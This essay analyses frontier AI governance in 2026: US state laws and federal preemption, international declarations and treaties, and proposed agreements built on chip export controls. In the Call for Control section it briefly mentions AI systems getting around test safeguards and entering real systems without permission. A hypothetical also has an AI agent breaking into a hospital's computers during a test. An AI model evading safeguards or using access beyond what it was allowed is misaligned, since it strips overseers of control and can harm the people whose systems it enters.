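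President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The attorney general's memo creating the task force, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". But the order did not cancel any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before a law is blocked, the Commerce Department must identify it, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block it.

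The lawsuits so far have challenged other kinds of AI law. Colorado's was the only state law the order named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Justice Department's own complaint against it relied on equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*), and an argument about racial or sexual discrimination would not help against SB 53. In August 2026 the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes another federal proposal, in July, that singled out Colorado's law even though the state had already repealed it.

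The threat may have discouraged some legislatures, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI. The following month, Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws.

The administration has also become less relaxed about frontier models. CSIS traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, but its June 2026 order instead created a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. About eleven days later, it used export controls to deny non-US citizens access to Mythos and another Anthropic model. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a second task force, set up in November to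 coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. The federal government is therefore an unusual holdout, because it will intervene forcefully over a particular model but gives developers no general rule to plan around.

### Trading federal rules for preemption

Some members of Congress want to preempt state laws and regulate developers in the same bill. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois does. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)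 quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI proposed a similar exchange that week, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would turn the shared parts of the three state laws into federal law, add a federal evaluation before each release, and then preempt the states. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warns that Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but the proposed federal evaluations rely on tests that nobody has yet developed and auditors who do not yet exist. Developers might therefore go years without working oversight. Khan also notes that the federal evaluator could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

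Congress could avoid Khan's gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal tests were ready. That would resemble a minimum participation condition, but would require a working regulator instead of a set number of signatures.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of proposals in the two chambers. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, finds legislators more willing to regulate, though perhaps not quickly. If anything passes, it looks most likely to be a law that both adds and removes rules, because Trump can still veto a bill that only adds them and Democrats can stop one that only removes them.

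### One national standard or several state ones

People who support regulating frontier AI can also favor a national standard. The federal government has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no state can match. It can negotiate with other countries, and voters in all 50 states choose the people who write its laws. A single regulator would also save companies from sending similar reports to several offices. States accept this reasoning when it favors them, as California and Illinois do in barring their own cities from regulating frontier developers.

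The patchwork could also become worse. A Michigan bill, as CSIS describes it, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on models over the previous year. It has no 10²⁶ threshold, so it could reach companies that the three existing laws exempt. If many states chose their own tests, a developer might struggle to work out which of its models each law covered. But the argument that state rules crush start-ups is weak for the current frontier laws, because a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents but would be exempt from the most expensive duties.

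The best argument for state action is that Congress has not yet set the standard that would replace state rules. States can also try different approaches before the whole country commits to one. Illinois will find out whether yearly audits reveal anything useful, and other legislatures can then decide whether to copy them. Rubenstein adds that Americans have not agreed on what a national AI policy should aim for, so a single policy would impose one side's answer on everyone. The states' basic approach has wider support than the dispute over preemption might suggest. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

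States have also left room to accept a federal standard voluntarily. California can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The Illinois bill, in its version before final passage, also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. A federal rule that met these conditions could replace much of the duplicate paperwork without preempting state law. Preemption is necessary only if Congress wants a weaker rule than the states will accept, or wants to stop them from adding to it.

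### Would a compact or a model statute help?

The three states could go beyond passing matching laws and join an interstate compact, a contract that each state's legislature enacts. Members must follow its terms on amendment and withdrawal, so no state could quietly weaken its rules to attract a developer. The states could also share auditors and confidential incident reports through a joint office.

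But the Constitution requires Congress to approve a compact that would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense, and opponents would surely say a joint regulator for frontier AI does that. If Congress approved, the compact would have the force of federal law and the commerce objection would largely disappear. Otherwise, the states could face another lawsuit, and Congress could still override them. A compact would give its members the most protection when Congress already supported them. It would also be slow to change, because every member state's legislature would have to pass the same amendment.

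States can adopt a model statute without anyone's permission, and SB 53 already serves as one. Massachusetts is considering a bill with the same thresholds. If states agreed on a text, they could remove small differences, such as the two deadlines for reporting incidents, before more states copy them. But no payments depend on adopting it, unlike the tobacco settlement money that led every settling state to pass the escrow statute. A state that ignores SB 53 also still benefits from most of what developers publish.

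Adoption by more states would mainly help protect the existing laws. More states could enforce the rules, and more members of Congress would have a home-state law to defend against preemption. But states would experiment less if they all used identical wording. If Illinois had copied California's text exactly, for example, no state would be about to require an independent audit.

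## Which countries have joined the international efforts on frontier AI, and which have refused?

Governments have signed far more joint texts on AI than US states have, but few of the texts bind anyone. Many countries belong to several groupings, some of which have little to do with safety. The main ones in late 2026 were:

| Text or body | Who has joined | Who is missing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
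| Council of Europe convention (2024) | The EU, US, UK, Canada, Japan and others have signed | China | Binding on those that ratify |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China | US, UK | None |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries | Not open to others | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | About two dozen companies | Meta, Chinese developers, most of xAI's signature | Voluntary |
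| Pax Silica (December 2025) | 24 signatories, including the US and EU | China | None |
| UN dialogue (July 2026) | All 193 UN members | Nobody | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 countries, including China and Russia | US | Treaty |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries at launch, 26 within days | US, China | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | None |

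Only the EU can fine anyone for breaking its rules. It fines companies that do business in Europe, but it doesn't fine foreign countries for having no AI law.

### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries signed a statement promising to make the technology open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. When reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons.

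A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration without concrete commitments. Signing such a text is therefore poor evidence that a government would accept a rule, and refusing to sign may reflect only a dispute about wording.

### A human rights treaty that largely leaves out frontier training

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first international treaty on AI meant to bind the countries that join it. Those countries must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty exempts national security and most research and development. A company training a frontier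 model would have few duties under it until somebody used or tested the model in a way that could affect people's rights.

The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. No large country can block it by staying out, but it can also take effect without any country that has a leading AI developer. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the country is not bound to carry out the treaty unless a later government ratifies it.

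### The companies that refused Europe's code

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories in August 2025.

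Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright terms overreached. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

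The European Commission said these companies would have to demonstrate compliance by other means and could expect more requests for information, but it did not punish them for refusing. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about $5 billion for a company with revenue of $165 billion, roughly what Meta had in 2024. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

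American states gave small cigarette makers a similar choice between signing the settlement and following the escrow statute. The arrangement works on companies because they want European customers, but it does nothing to make the United States or China adopt similar rules.

The EU has also loosened parts of the Act. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Those duties are separate from the rules on frontier models.

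### All 193 countries in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

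The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that wants many members may therefore have to offer them something besides safety, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund.

The dialogue can't make rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A separate UN scientific panel of 40 experts has a three-year term, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

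### Beijing's organisation and Washington's supply chain

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but for a year no country publicly announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

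The agreement is a treaty, so the organisation has a firmer legal basis than any of the recent declarations. But a treaty can bind its members to run an office together without limiting what their companies build. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and its announced aims are international cooperation and global governance, but neither description amounts to a safety rule for frontier models.

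The United States leads a group with a different purpose. Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other things AI depends on. Its members signed a nonbinding declaration at its launch in December 2025. Ten more, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

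Members may get some practical benefits. The State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects. Tanner and colleagues describe the plan as a system to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting in Panama. If it works, other members could join. Countries outside the group might then wait longer for shipments, but that would be only an inconvenience. The group does not ask its members to test or restrain their models.

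Pax Silica's members control much of the equipment needed to build frontier AI, but they formed the group to protect supply chains. The governments most interested in safety have written separate texts, which offer signatories no chips or customs privileges.

### The Call for Control

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, just before world leaders met at the UN. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and entering real systems without permission.

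*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, lists 22 signatories. Two are Finnish leaders and one is the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) had 26 by 25 September. The numbers in news reports differed partly because it is easy to mix up people, countries and the Commission. The United States and China had still not signed by 25 September, and Britain, France and Japan were not on the launch list either.

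The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would be a large change, but agreeing to explore the idea would not commit any state to creating it.

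Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, told the broadcaster NRK that the appeal had no real power (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). The leaders set no penalty for staying out and let other governments sign later on the same terms. A government that waits therefore loses nothing, unlike the small cigarette makers that had 60 days to claim an exempt share.

A weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later. That is only one favourable case, though, and it involved a handful of chemicals with likely substitutes.

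### The Paris Call

France brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November 2026 to agree a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was on the first list but not the second.

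Even the text varied. The French and Dutch versions included verification among the urgent priorities, and Canada's did not.

The companies committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways of shutting models down. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, which many laws handle unclearly. But it applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it would not cover copies of a Mistral model that people had already downloaded. The promise to support independent evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to the company's judgement. On incidents, the signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but set no deadlines. They recognised only the value of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

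According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Google and Meta had both made voluntary safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Google had signed the EU code, so neither company opposes every such text. The code gives Google an easier way to comply with a law it must follow anyway, whereas the Paris Call offers mainly goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, which suggests that some developers value that goodwill.

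### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, have also been negotiating directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. Their governments then planned a dialogue on AI, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first between the two countries under Trump.

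After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced plans to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Such a channel could help if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test and Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack. But it would work only if the two sides agreed on what to report and how quickly. Even California and New York, whose laws are nearly identical, chose different reporting deadlines. The channel also would not restrict what either country may build.

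The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave a narrower account in a television interview the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

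Bessent's wording left the scope of the understanding between Trump and Xi unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations. The report also mentions other safeguards without naming them. The new understanding seems broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not cover how companies train, test or release civilian models.

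The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Researchers normally reserve that word for systems far beyond human ability. Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, but they did not agree on a definition. A promise about "super intelligence" might therefore apply to a targeting program already in use or only to a machine that does not yet exist.

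Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new restrictions will test the truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

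### The reasons they give

The Trump administration's main objection is to international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump also opposed global rules in Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

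This argument has some merit. Most of the governments behind the Call for Control have no leading developer, so they would give up little under the rules they propose, while American companies would bear much of the burden. If inspectors could not check Chinese laboratories, a global rule might restrain only the side that obeyed it. But the argument is stronger against a binding limit than against sharing incident reports, which would burden the United States little. Washington has accepted a channel with Beijing for incidents, so it seems to object more to international bodies and to rules that slow its companies than to cooperation itself.

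China says it objects to exclusive groups. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed forming such groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China prefers the UN and its own new organisation. It also signed the 2025 Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign.

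This objection applies well to Pax Silica and American chip controls, but less well to the Call for Control, which any country's leader can endorse and which proposes that the UN explore a new institution. Xi's appeals for safety coordination may be sincere, but he risks little by making them while the United States is refusing global rules. If the United States accepted such rules, China would have to show whether it would let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

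### Nine-tenths of the computing power

The UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If every country except these two signed the Call for Control and enforced it perfectly at home, the agreement would cover about a tenth of that computing power. This fits the finding that coalitions of unequal countries often grow by adding members that contribute little to the common good.

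The share is a rough guide, because a government can influence more than the machines on its territory. The EU can influence American developers through its market, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their Paris promises without their government. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, and the EU has less power over a model that nobody offers to Europeans.

None of the safety texts penalises a country for staying out. Their sponsors may have had little choice, since a threat would probably have put off some signatories, and the tax dispute had shown how the United States could retaliate. The most serious penalty on any country in this field is the American restriction on chip sales to China. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Washington imposed these controls to preserve its lead. They may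 slow Chinese developers, but they give Beijing no reason to join a safety agreement, because China could not get them lifted by signing the Paris Call or testing its models more carefully.

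## What do proposed AI agreements do about countries that refuse to join?

Existing AI safety agreements between governments do not penalize countries for staying out, but researchers have drafted agreements that would. The harshest would deny outsiders advanced chips and, as a last resort, let members disable a dangerous project by force. Others rely on trade, offers of chips or shared technology. Several of the drafts depend on a handful of countries controlling the supply of AI chips.

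### A halt that starts with two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to control superintelligence.

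The United States and China would have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would form an executive council, which could later admit other governments.

Members would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. They could still buy chips and run existing models, and they could request inspections of one another. In a later post about countries that stay out, MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

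Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that haven't joined. Members would also ban imports of those countries' AI services, which could otherwise undercut members' companies. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, if those failed, use sabotage or military force.

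A member could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider. A government that meant to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to give up its hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

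### Trading only with certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes relying more on trade. A new international organisation would check whether a country's AI regulation meets a minimum standard, and certify the country instead of its companies. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI from those countries had gone into the product, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. Aviation already has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of the agency's standards.

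Any group of countries could start such a scheme, but it would put little pressure on others until most large markets had joined. Members would gain the right to trade freely with one another, and a country that left or lost its certificate would lose that right. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would make joining cheaper.

Members might announce a ban on trade with outsiders and then leave others to enforce it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the ban a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it. However, the researchers accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that one key state's exit could lead others to leave.

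The import ban would also be difficult to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs because customs officers could not recognise them. Officers also could not tell by looking at a German car whether an uncertified model had helped design it. A ban on selling the model itself would be easier to enforce. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a project into its military or intelligence services and stay certified.

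*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. If a model's training compute exceeded a certain threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A reluctant government would give up less under this treaty than under MIRI's ban, because a developer that passed the audit could continue its work.

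But the institutes would need tests good enough to justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a government could reasonably dispute a ruling against its leading company. They also found that proposals for international agreements set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments that agree to set a threshold could still disagree about how high it should be.

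### Chips in exchange for a slower pace

The next plan would use chips mainly as an inducement. In October 2026, after leaders of several American developers had called for a slowdown, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, argued that the United States could not expect China to slow down while still restricting China's access to chips. The paper uses the example of a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate AI development.

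Without a deal, China has fewer chips than the United States but can concentrate on finding better algorithms, perhaps with AI's help. If it accepted the ban and the chip restrictions stayed, it would give up its best chance of catching up and still have fewer chips, so it would do better to refuse. LawAI proposes that if China accepts the ban, the United States should give it access to the world's chips on equal terms. The United States could keep its restrictions until then as something to trade.

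Washington would have to give up its lead. LawAI compares this with the nuclear agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal arsenals. Some American proposals offer China less than parity. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes letting China buy chips whose quality would depend on what its own factories could make, so that the American advantage stayed about the same. By LawAI's reasoning, that would give Beijing no reason to slow down.

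It is also unclear how much Beijing wants the chips. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that exporting such chips was "possibly decisive in the AI race". The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not even want them. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, yet Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, found that licensed chips were still not being shipped in September. Chinese companies that need computing power now may want American chips more than their government does, because it wants a domestic chip industry. LawAI's offer is worth most if the government comes to want the chips as much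 as the companies do.

The plan has no terms for withdrawal or for third countries. If China broke the deal, the United States could stop selling chips but could not recover those it had delivered. A developer in the Gulf or India could carry on unless the two governments agreed to restrict its chip supply as well.

### Countries that would rather not depend on either

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, instead describes a partnership of mid-sized economies, or "bridge powers", that would pool computing power, energy, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. A few countries would start and others could join later. Sweden, for instance, could contribute low-carbon electricity, and others chips.

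Their main example is Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model that even allies could not count on keeping access to. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave access to the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO. Ten days later, the American export order cut them off until July. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone.

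Members of the partnership would have guaranteed access to its models and a say in how it trained them. Outsiders would face no penalty, and a member that left would presumably lose access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first. It would also add another frontier developer whose agreement a later halt would need. But it would give Europe something to bargain with, whereas today Europe gives up very little by promising not to build the most advanced models.

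Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI compute, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to last until at least 2030. New methods let data centres in different countries share a training run, but they don't add any chips, and nobody has shown that the most promising methods work for the largest models.

Apart from the conditional treaty, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Who starts | What members gain | What outsiders lose | How a member leaves |
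|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | US and China | Chips, mutual inspection, shared computing power | Chips, chipmaking machines, sales of AI services | A year's notice, giving up large clusters |
| Certification | Any group, ideally with large markets | Free trade in AI, help with monitoring | Sales of AI products, possibly chips | By losing its certificate and the trade |
| Chips for pace | US and China | A slower race, and equal access to chips for China | Nothing specified | No terms |
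| Bridge powers | A few mid-sized economies | Shared models and a say in them | Nothing | No terms |

### Who controls the chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. It prints their extremely fine circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production of the special memory that the chips need. China is trying to reproduce every step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow.

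A coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could deny new chips to almost any other country, because no country outside the group could quickly build a replacement industry. Withholding chips would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design them. China falls between these cases because it lacks the best chips but has its own designers, factories and engineers.

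The governments that have shown the most interest in safety control little of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is an exception, as it signed the Paris Call in November and is home to ASML. It could in theory make ASML's exports depend on a buyer's safety rules, but that would put one of its most valuable industries at risk and might provoke American retaliation.

A coalition can also limit chip sales without banning them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a quota for each buyer and approval before each sale. A country that met some of the rules could then get some of the chips. Every supplier would have to respect the quotas, because buyers would otherwise go to one that didn't.

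Selling a chip under licence does not guarantee that the buyer will keep it or use it as promised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on, but do not themselves provide, the ability to check how a buyer uses a chip, notice when it goes to a third country, and stop a banned customer from renting equivalent computing power online. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check where a chip is, who is using it and whether the work is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

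Washington has recently tried to stop Chinese companies from training models on rented chips in Malaysia and Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips stay outside China.

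The rule could slow Chinese AI development. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. A coalition could use the same method on any holdout that rents the coalition's chips. At present, however, no safety promise by China would lift the rule. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as caught between making deals over chips and strictly enforcing the controls, and considered something in between most likely. LawAI's trade would require a government that could do both, because China must believe that a deal would end the restrictions and that they would otherwise stay in place.

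### How the leverage wears away

Chips matter less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. On sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, the work would then take about nine days instead of two years.

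Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts both training and research into better algorithms. Members would interview researchers, track where they work, and forbid their own citizens from helping with banned research anywhere. This is conceivable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

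Restricting research would still severely limit scientific freedom, and it would not bind researchers in countries outside the coalition. MIRI concedes that their research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years. Denying these countries chips might even speed up that research, because a country that cannot buy computing power has more reason to develop AI that needs less of it.

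The chips a country already has are a more immediate problem, because a sales ban doesn't remove them, although they wear out and fall behind newer ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. On their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would need about four months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. MIRI therefore wants countries with many chips to join early, instead of waiting for a sales ban to weaken them.

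A holdout may not need to train anything, because developers of open-weight models publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in December that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap for hacking.

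If the leading companies stopped today and everyone else continued, a country that had never trained a model could soon have one as good as today's best public model. If Moonshot and Amazon stopped publishing too, the country would keep the models it had already downloaded. It would still need chips to run a large model for many users, so a ban on chip sales would limit how widely it could use the model but would do less to stop a small group from using it for one attack. An agreement to prevent misuse therefore needs to include the open-weight developers' governments. An agreement to prevent superintelligence can still work despite today's downloads if nobody can improve them much further.

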